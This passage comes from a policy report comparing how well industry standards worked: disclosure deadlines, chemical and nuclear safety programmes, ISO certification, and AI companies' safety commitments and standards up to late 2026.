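The case also shows how weakly embargoes are enforced. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, complained in November that security companies had published details of another flaw about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue, who works for a security company that had kept the secret, argued that the system depends on trust. A company that breaks an embargo gets immediate publicity, though it can lose early access to information about later flaws.

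AI makes each day that a flaw stays secret riskier. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains the new policy that Project Zero announced on 13 November 2026. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers with the same tools are more likely to find them too. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details after a patch gives users little protection.

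| From | Project Zero's rule |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Publish after 90 days, or sooner if the vendor releases a patch |
| February 2015 | Allow 14 more days if the vendor commits to a date |
| January 2020 | Publish after 90 days even if the patch comes earlier |
| 2021 | Publish 30 days after a patch that meets the deadline |
| July 2025 | Also name the vendor and product within a week of the report |
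| November 2026 | Publish 90 days after the report, with no grace period |
| February 2027 | Publish after 60 days |
| January 2028 | Publish after 30 days |

Willis (2025) announced the 2025 change as a trial. Project Zero hoped it would help companies that build on other people's software prepare for a patch.

These deadlines are demanding. The PHP team would have met a 90-day limit but missed a 60-day one. From 2019 to 2021, Microsoft and Apple took more than 60 days on average to fix a flaw, and of the eight vendors in Schoen's table, only Linux had an average that would meet a 30-day limit. AI may help vendors write patches faster, but it also gives them more reports to review. Between July and mid-October, the PHP team confirmed and published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

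Vendors told Project Zero that very short deadlines could backfire. Some might stop trying to meet them, and others might fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones. Silvanovich's own argument raises another difficulty. Project Zero used to defend publishing unpatched flaws by arguing that turning a report into a real attack took a lot of skill and effort. If AI has removed most of that effort, publishing a flaw before its patch harms users more than it did in 2015. She answers that secrecy also protects users less than it did, and the gradual schedule is a compromise between publication and secrecy.

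The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds a legal duty to report exploited flaws, which researchers do not have to enforce. From 11 September 2026, makers of products with digital elements must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From December 2027, they must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and fix flaws without delay. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

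The law covers some cases that Project Zero cannot, such as an attack that only the vendor has noticed. But the early reports go to authorities, so the public may hear nothing. The reporting duty would not have applied to the PHP problem in 2024, when nobody was known to be exploiting it. The act also exempts non-commercial stewards of open-source software from fines.

### What the threat depends on

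Project Zero needs no permission from a vendor at any stage. Its researchers can demonstrate a flaw in Windows on their own computers, wait for the disclosure deadline to pass and publish. The vendor can hardly deny a flaw that anyone can reproduce, though it can object to the timing.

Few other conduct standards let outsiders prove a violation. webXray could count cookies from outside, but the companies could answer that private contracts made the cookies lawful. An outsider can test what a released AI model does, but not whether its developer ran the safety tests it promised before release. Even the state laws that require developers to report AI incidents depend on the developer noticing and admitting them.

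Proof that a firm has broken a norm does little unless publishing it hurts the firm. Everyone could see that the iPhone had a different port, but Apple kept it for 11 years because customers kept buying iPhones. An unpatched flaw is more urgent because it exposes customers to attack, which gives them a reason to demand a patch. When breaking a safety rule has no immediate victim, the pressure would have to come from someone else, such as an insurer or a large customer that reads the published findings.

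The firm also has to be able to respond to the threat. Microsoft could hire more engineers or change its release schedule, but the PHP team in 2024 was short of people and could not agree on a fix. A deadline would have forced a decision, possibly a bad one. The foundation has since asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security work.

Finally, the researcher has to withstand the vendor's response. In 2005 the network equipment maker Cisco went to court to stop a researcher, Michael Lynn, from spreading details of a flaw in its products. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Google can afford lawyers, pays its researchers whether or not vendors like them, and has carried out its threat to publish 95 times. An outsider who depended on the vendor for funding or access would find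 it much harder to do the same.

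## Safety and environmental standards in other industries

A rule about how a chemical plant handles toxic waste is a conduct standard, so it resembles an AI safety rule more closely than a charging port standard does. Some of these industrial rules are old enough that researchers have measured their results, mostly in the United States, where the law requires factories to report their toxic emissions.

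### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join it. Nash, who catalogued the environmental codes of US trade associations, found them only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

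Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, which specified what firms should do but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a firm could comply by using less office paper. Each firm graded its own progress annually, and its chief executive signed the report. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that fell short, but it never did, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

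King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, cut their pollution faster than other firms. They studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned roughly a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

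Large, well-known firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, as the theory predicts, because they had the most to lose from a bad reputation. Firms that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. After 1990 members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study therefore contains no sign that the programme made firms cleaner, though it doesn't establish that the programme made them dirtier.

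Firms choose whether to join, which makes the comparison harder. The programme will look worse than it is if firms join because they find pollution hard to cut, and better if they join when they were about to cut it anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking at each firm's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it should not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. An early draft found that members did no better on average, and 7 to 9 per cent worse in several versions of the analysis. The version published in 2013 estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither the draft nor the published paper found a reduction.

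The results for accidents were much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an effect about a fifth as large. A likely reason the results were better for accidents than for emissions is that an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A code that spreads good practice can help firms do what is already in their interest, even if nobody enforces it.

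Members may also have gained from the programme without cutting pollution. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the industry set up its new institution.

### What outside certification changed

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005. If the programme had failed only because nobody checked on members, their performance should then have improved relative to other firms. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity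 of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

The auditors checked that a company had a management system and could show progress towards its own goals, but they did not require it to meet an emissions limit. These results are therefore weak evidence of how audits of actual pollution would work. By 2002 government rules, which also applied to non-members, covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, compared with 13 per cent in 1988.

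The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members. The reduction is therefore weak evidence of the programme's effect, because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years King and Lenox studied.

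### ISO 14001

ISO 14001, published in 1996, is the most widely used standard for environmental management. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, write a plan, assign responsibilities and have a way to correct problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on pollution. In the standard's early years, setting up the system and getting the first audit cost each facility from $25,000 to more than $100,000.

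Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 US facilities, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They counted the months in which regulators listed each facility as breaking clean air rules. Their main estimate is that certification reduced the time a facility spent in violation by about 25 days a year.

The raw gap was much smaller, about four days a year, with certified facilities in violation 11.4 per cent of the time and others 12.5 per cent. The larger figure adjusts for which facilities seek certification. Facilities with mixed records or frequent inspections were more likely to be certified, so certified facilities would probably have done worse than average without certification. The adjustment is reasonable, and other models gave results in the same direction, but most of the estimated gain depends on it.

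The same two researchers found in *Covenants with weak swords* that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, reached a favourable conclusion about the standard for large makers of transport equipment. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a result for dominant firms.

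Potoski and Prakash suggest two reasons ISO 14001 might succeed where Responsible Care did not. Outside auditors deter deliberate cheating, and the management system catches violations caused by ignorance. The first reason looks weaker now, because Responsible Care later modelled its certification on ISO 14001 and saw no measurable gain. Outside rewards may matter more. Ford required its suppliers to get certificates, and all nine regulators Potoski and Prakash interviewed took a certificate as a sign of some commitment. Regulators could also fine a facility for breaking the underlying law, and Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work if that law were weaker.

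### Decoupling

A firm can hold a certificate without changing what its staff do, which researchers call decoupling. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, which draws on work by Aravind and Christmann among others, attributes the standard's uneven results to this kind of symbolic adoption. When researchers graded certified facilities by how well they had implemented the standard, only the high-quality implementers had better environmental performance than uncertified facilities. Certified facilities as a whole did not differ significantly from uncertified ones.

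King and Lenox explain that a shared label can make matters worse by making bad firms harder to identify. Without one, firms respond to public pressure in different ways, and those differences can help outsiders tell them apart. After an accident, a firm can also cite its membership as evidence that it was not negligent. The websites that sent meaningless P3P policies similarly benefited from an empty signal.

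Most research on ISO 14001 is poorly suited to detecting decoupling. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, reviewed the 94 most rigorous of nearly 2,800 papers that their search turned up. The share reporting gains varied widely by outcome:

| Outcome | Papers | Share reporting gains |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 14 | 100% |
| Quality of environmental practices | 20 | 95% |
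| Use of energy and resources | 13 | 92% |
| Waste | 19 | 84% |
| Air pollution | 16 | 63% |
| Water contamination | 6 | 33% |

About 81 per cent of the 94 papers measured environmental effects by asking people, usually the managers responsible for the system, for their impressions, and only 14 per cent used emissions databases. Almost half of the research came from the United States, Spain and Canada, which held less than 8 per cent of the world's certificates, while China held about 35 per cent. The high shares are therefore weak evidence, and the lower ones for air and water pollution are probably more accurate.

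### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Teams that include engineers from other operators visit each plant, rate it and report to its managers. Chief executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

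In the main study of INPO, published in 1994, Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, who summarise his work, give three reasons for the contrast with Responsible Care. There were far fewer firms. Government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that didn't. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, stood behind INPO as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO usually kept its assessments private, but it twice passed one to the NRC, which made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

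An operator that ignored the inspectors therefore risked losing its licence to run the plant. Two disclosures were apparently enough to make the threat credible. Project Zero has similarly had to publish only a small share of its findings before a patch was available.

Nobody can compare INPO's members with non-members, because the whole industry joined at about the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is a common problem with programmes in concentrated industries. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, which may explain some of the improvement. The evidence for INPO comes from one scholar's detailed history, while the evidence against Responsible Care comes from thousands of plants.

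### Case studies for AI safety standards

In *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*, Karnofsky (2024) released several dozen studies that he had requested a year earlier to inform work on AI standards. Most were funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker he co-founded. He favoured high-stakes fields such as nuclear power, work with dangerous germs, aviation and banking. He asked who wrote each standard, who audited it, how auditors avoided being fooled, and what happened to firms that stopped complying. The collection includes studies of nuclear safety standards and the Basel III banking rules.

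Karnofsky had hoped to publish his reflections with the studies but had not finished them, so the collection came out without general conclusions. It also can't provide a base rate, because its contributors did not choose their cases at random.

His own pilot study, on farm animal welfare, offers some lessons, though it rests on one conversation with an advocate, Lewis Bollard. Welfare codes that mostly described existing farm practices had almost universal adoption, while stricter codes from independent groups had fewer participants. The first version of a code mattered a great deal because participation tended to stay the same through later revisions. Even without audits, companies that signed up had some reason to comply, since a whistleblower or undercover investigator could expose a false claim, which might lead to a fraud case.

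### Who could see a breach, and who could punish it

| Rule | Who could see a breach | Who could punish it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Researchers, years later | The trade association, which never expelled anyone | No sign of lower emissions, probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Auditors, for management systems only | The trade association | No measurable change |
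| ISO 14001 | Auditors, and regulators where a firm broke the law | Auditors, regulators and some large customers | Mixed |
| INPO | Visiting engineers | The NRC, the insurer and other operators | Judged highly successful, with no comparison group |
| EU charging port law | Anyone | Authorities that can block sales | Apple complied early |
| Project Zero's deadline | The researcher who found the flaw | The same researcher, by publishing | Vendors met about 95% of deadlines |

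Chemical firms and phone makers both made promises that required little of them. Chemical companies joined a programme that let them set their own targets, and Apple signed a memorandum that let it keep its own connector. In both cases, firms got credit for joining whether or not they changed anything.

Violations by chemical firms were much harder to detect. Evaluating Responsible Care required a federal law on emissions reporting and years of statistical work, and King and Lenox finished about ten years after the programme began. They say a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. They propose that "informed outsiders", such as regulators, independent certifiers and the press, check compliance and impose penalties, because a trade association lacks the independence and legal freedom to do so.

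Responsible Care later used outside auditors, but they received information only about management systems, and the programme had never expelled a member. INPO's inspectors came from inside the industry, but they could see far more than the public and could report what they found to a regulator with the authority to close the plant.

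## What AI companies have done with the commitments and standards they already have

AI companies have been making safety promises to governments since 2023. Most are loose conduct standards, because several firms accepted the same text, but it seldom specifies exactly what a company must do. Responsible Care gave chemical firms much the same freedom.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to report what the models can and cannot do, to label AI-generated sound and images, and to protect their model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training,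 and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

The White House set up no way of checking whether the companies kept these promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first full audit in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For weight security, for example, the three indicators were whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

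The companies' average score across the eight commitments was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest, with 13. Weight security had the lowest average of any commitment, at 17 per cent. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on it, and none got full marks.

A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company that protected its weights without saying so would have kept its promise and still scored zero. It might have kept quiet for good reason, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. However, for each of the three weight security questions, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that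 companies left their weights unguarded, and much stronger evidence that outsiders could not tell whether they had.

Some points were also easy to get. A company that made no audio or image models got all four points for labelling such output, which added 13 percentage points to its total. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium, and another for reporting their models' capabilities, which companies have to do anyway to sell them. The average could therefore be too high or too low, and it cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did.

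The largest developers did best. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. This fits the idea that well-known firms have more to gain from looking responsible. But Wang and colleagues point out that some commitments suited these companies better, since most of the others do not develop their own models.

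### The grades in 2026

In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a newer audit, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked seven AI researchers and governance experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five, including xAI and the French company Mistral, scored below 1.

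These grades measure safety practices in general, including military work and harm to users, so they aren't a direct update of the White House scores. They also depend partly on a company's attitude to the institute, since one indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Four companies did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

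The reviewers' specific findings are more useful than the grades. They found that almost no company let anyone independent review its safety evaluations. Outside testers examine some models, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay them. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after broad use inside the company. A company can therefore earn full credit for outside red-teaming even if its staff have already been exposed to the risks the testers were looking for.

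### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, companies at a summit in Seoul agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework naming the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and the steps the company would take to stay below them. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The law firm Freshfields records in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that the thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Most AI commitments of the time had no deadline, so the Seoul commitments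 are unusually easy to judge.

Some companies published their safety policies in the week of the deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that METR updates, shows that six companies had published nothing by March 2025, the month after the summit. Nine months later, it still listed the same six as having published nothing.

| Framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
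| Draft in March 2025, published later that year | xAI |
| Published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Eleven of the 20 signatories, or 55 per cent, had therefore published close to the deadline. Little changed afterwards. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in 2026. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one by late 2025, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that five of the eight companies in default were not Chinese.

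All the large American developers published something, so what they wrote matters more than whether they published. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

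Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding standard for a young industry, but they calculated that a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure severity, and several companies said only that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause. Stelling and colleagues scored the documents and did not check what the companies did, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its framework.

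As of February 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had partly complied with their Seoul summit commitments. They had published frameworks, but an outsider would struggle to tell when a company had crossed one of its own thresholds. xAI had stalled with only a draft, as had the companies that promised a framework and published none. Not all of the frameworks resulted from the summit, since Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, eight months earlier.

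### A pause that depends on rivals

The early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever other companies were doing. In version 3.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause on its own and promised only to consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors.

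Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. In the video-calling example, the safety rule cost a firm $20 million and prevented $50 million of harm. Suppose the rule also drove customers to a careless rival, where they caused $45 million of additional harm. If only one firm followed the rule, it would then prevent a net $5 million of harm and would no longer look worth the cost.

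Critics reply that the argument is too convenient. The company that profits from continuing also estimates how much harm its rivals would do, and every developer can make the same estimate about the others. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and others described a race to the bottom. The commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul in 2024 made no exception for what competitors do, so a pause that depends on rivals is weaker than what the company promised.

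The same reviewers say Anthropic's framework is still the most detailed in the industry. It provides for outsiders to review the company's risk reports and check whether it follows its own procedures. Anthropic has thus given up some of its promise about what it will do but kept more of its promises about what it will disclose. It has published four more versions of the framework since February. Stelling and colleagues observe that when companies don't explain such revisions, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment.

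Other companies have also weakened their commitments. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had retreated too. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But they would all stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

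If the companies are sincere about their offer to pause, they are in the situation Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia, and a verified agreement could let them all pause. But a company that never intends to pause could make the same offer with little risk of having to keep it, because the conditions are so hard to meet. Their public statements alone do not show which is true.

### Europe's code of practice

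The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Harmonised standards were meant to tell companies how to meet these duties, but they are late, so a code of practice does this in the meantime. Independent experts wrote the code in a process open to many interested parties, which makes it closer to a consensus standard than the White House or Seoul commitments. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

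Companies can choose whether to sign the EU code of practice, but those that refuse must still prove in some other way that they meet their legal duties. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. According to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), observers also expected signatories to get lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

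Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025, three weeks after publication. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Neither list includes a Chinese company.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), and TechInformed reports that it criticized the code for "overreach".

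xAI's choice is surprising if safety rules are the ones that cost companies most. It accepted the safety chapter and rejected the rules on copyright and disclosure, which affect the data a company trains on and what it must reveal about its models. A possible explanation is that the safety chapter leaves a company more room to decide what compliance means.

Signing the code has also been a poor guide to the quality of a company's safety work. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades for safety frameworks, Meta got a C-minus without signing. xAI got a D after signing the safety chapter, and Mistral got an F after signing all three chapters.

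### Two more pledges in 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord's four points concentrate on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

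The accord had no deadlines until December, when its signatories agreed to form internal safety monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The public will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor. But the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. As with Responsible Care, what the auditors examine will matter more than when companies hire them.

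The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Ten companies signed it: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Published lists differ slightly because new signatories can still join. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), for example, omits Sakana AI and adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the six countries in Stanciuc's report.

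Developers who signed the declaration agreed to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep this promise without changing anything. Developers also promised to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training. This promise is firmer, but outsiders have no way to test the mechanisms. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as weak.

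| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | White House accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
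| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all five. A missing signature is weaker evidence than an open refusal like Meta's in 2025, since a company may object to the host or the timing as much as to the content. Google, for instance, signed a different set of ten principles, the Dumfries House Principles, within a month of the Paris meeting. These followed a meeting with King Charles III. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the other signatories.

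### The protocol that rivals adopted

AI companies adopted a common technical format for connecting AI agents to other software much faster and more completely than any of these pledges. AI agents carry out tasks using tools such as a calendar or a company's database. Each agent once needed its own connector for each tool, so linking 10 agents to 100 tools could take 1,000 connectors. With the common format, each agent and each tool needs only one implementation, for a total of 110.

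Anthropic released such a format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024 and likened it to a USB-C port. OpenAI, one of its main competitors, began supporting it across its products in March 2025, and Google and Amazon also backed it. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI, Google and others as part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that by February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that make tools available to agents. It estimates that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

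Roberts and Ziosi saw little need for different companies' models to connect to one another, but models do need to connect to tools, and each new MCP tool made the protocol more useful to every company that supported it. OpenAI also had little to lose by accepting a rival's design, because no company yet had a large set of tools that worked only with its own agents. In the terms of Farrell and Simcoe's game, the winner's private bonus was small, and giving the protocol to a foundation made it smaller.

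MCP began as one company's format and became a multi-firm standard only when the foundation took it over, rather than through companies agreeing on a specification and then implementing it. Bucknall and colleagues add that a small number of people and companies still control the protocol, and that its governance lacks the IETF's formal accountability.

The early internet's designers neglected security, and fixing it took decades because each operator gained little from a safer protocol until others adopted it too. Bucknall and colleagues warn that agent protocols could accumulate security flaws that are similarly hard to fix later. So even within a standard that rivals willingly share, the parts that protect other people may spread more slowly than the parts that make products work.

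### Content labels and management certificates

Two other standards fall between MCP and the safety pledges. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a specification for labels that record where a picture, video or sound recording came from. A company's image generator can attach a signed record that AI made the picture, and software can check the signature to detect whether anyone has altered the record. The format is an interoperability standard because one company's software has to read another's labels, but showing the label to viewers is a matter of conduct because it mostly benefits people who might otherwise be fooled.

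Of the eight companies in Wang and colleagues' audit that made audio or visual models, six sat on C2PA's steering committee, and the other two, Apple and Stability AI, had no connection to it. But a C2PA label helps only if it reaches the viewer. It is usually stored in the file, and it can be lost when a platform compresses an upload or someone takes a screenshot. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with this label to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was not real. One video is a small test, but the result is striking because Google and Meta, which run several of the largest platforms, had both helped govern the standard.

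An AI company can easily attach the labels and get credit for it, but a platform has little reason to show them, since they bring in no new users and can make popular videos less appealing. Similarly, websites recorded opt-out strings correctly, but most advertisers never received them.

A company gets certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, by showing an outside auditor that it has an AI policy, has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, and corrects problems. The auditor does not test whether a model is safe, so a certified company could still be selling a dangerous one. Amazon's cloud business received a certificate for several AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic received one in January 2025. Google and Microsoft also hold certificates for some of their services.

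These companies sell AI to businesses, which often ask suppliers for proof of good management, for example in information security. As with ISO 14001, a certificate alone will not show which companies have implemented the standard well.

### Outcomes so far

Only the Seoul commitments have reached an agreed date. For the rest, the table gives the outcome as of December 2026 and the date when the five-year rule makes it final.

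| Commitment or standard | Firms | Outcome | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul frameworks | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Complies in part | Feb 2025 |
| Seoul frameworks | xAI, Mistral | Stalls | Feb 2025 |
| White House commitments of 2023 | The same six as in the first row | Complies in part | July 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Complies in part | July 2030 |
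| EU code of practice | Meta | Forks | July 2030 |
| Paris Call | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Complies in part | Nov 2031 |
| Paris Call | Google, Meta | Ignores | Nov 2031 |
| Model Context Protocol | Google, OpenAI | Complies | Dec 2030 |
| C2PA labels | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Complies in part | Jan 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Anthropic | Complies | Dec 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Complies in part | Dec 2028 |

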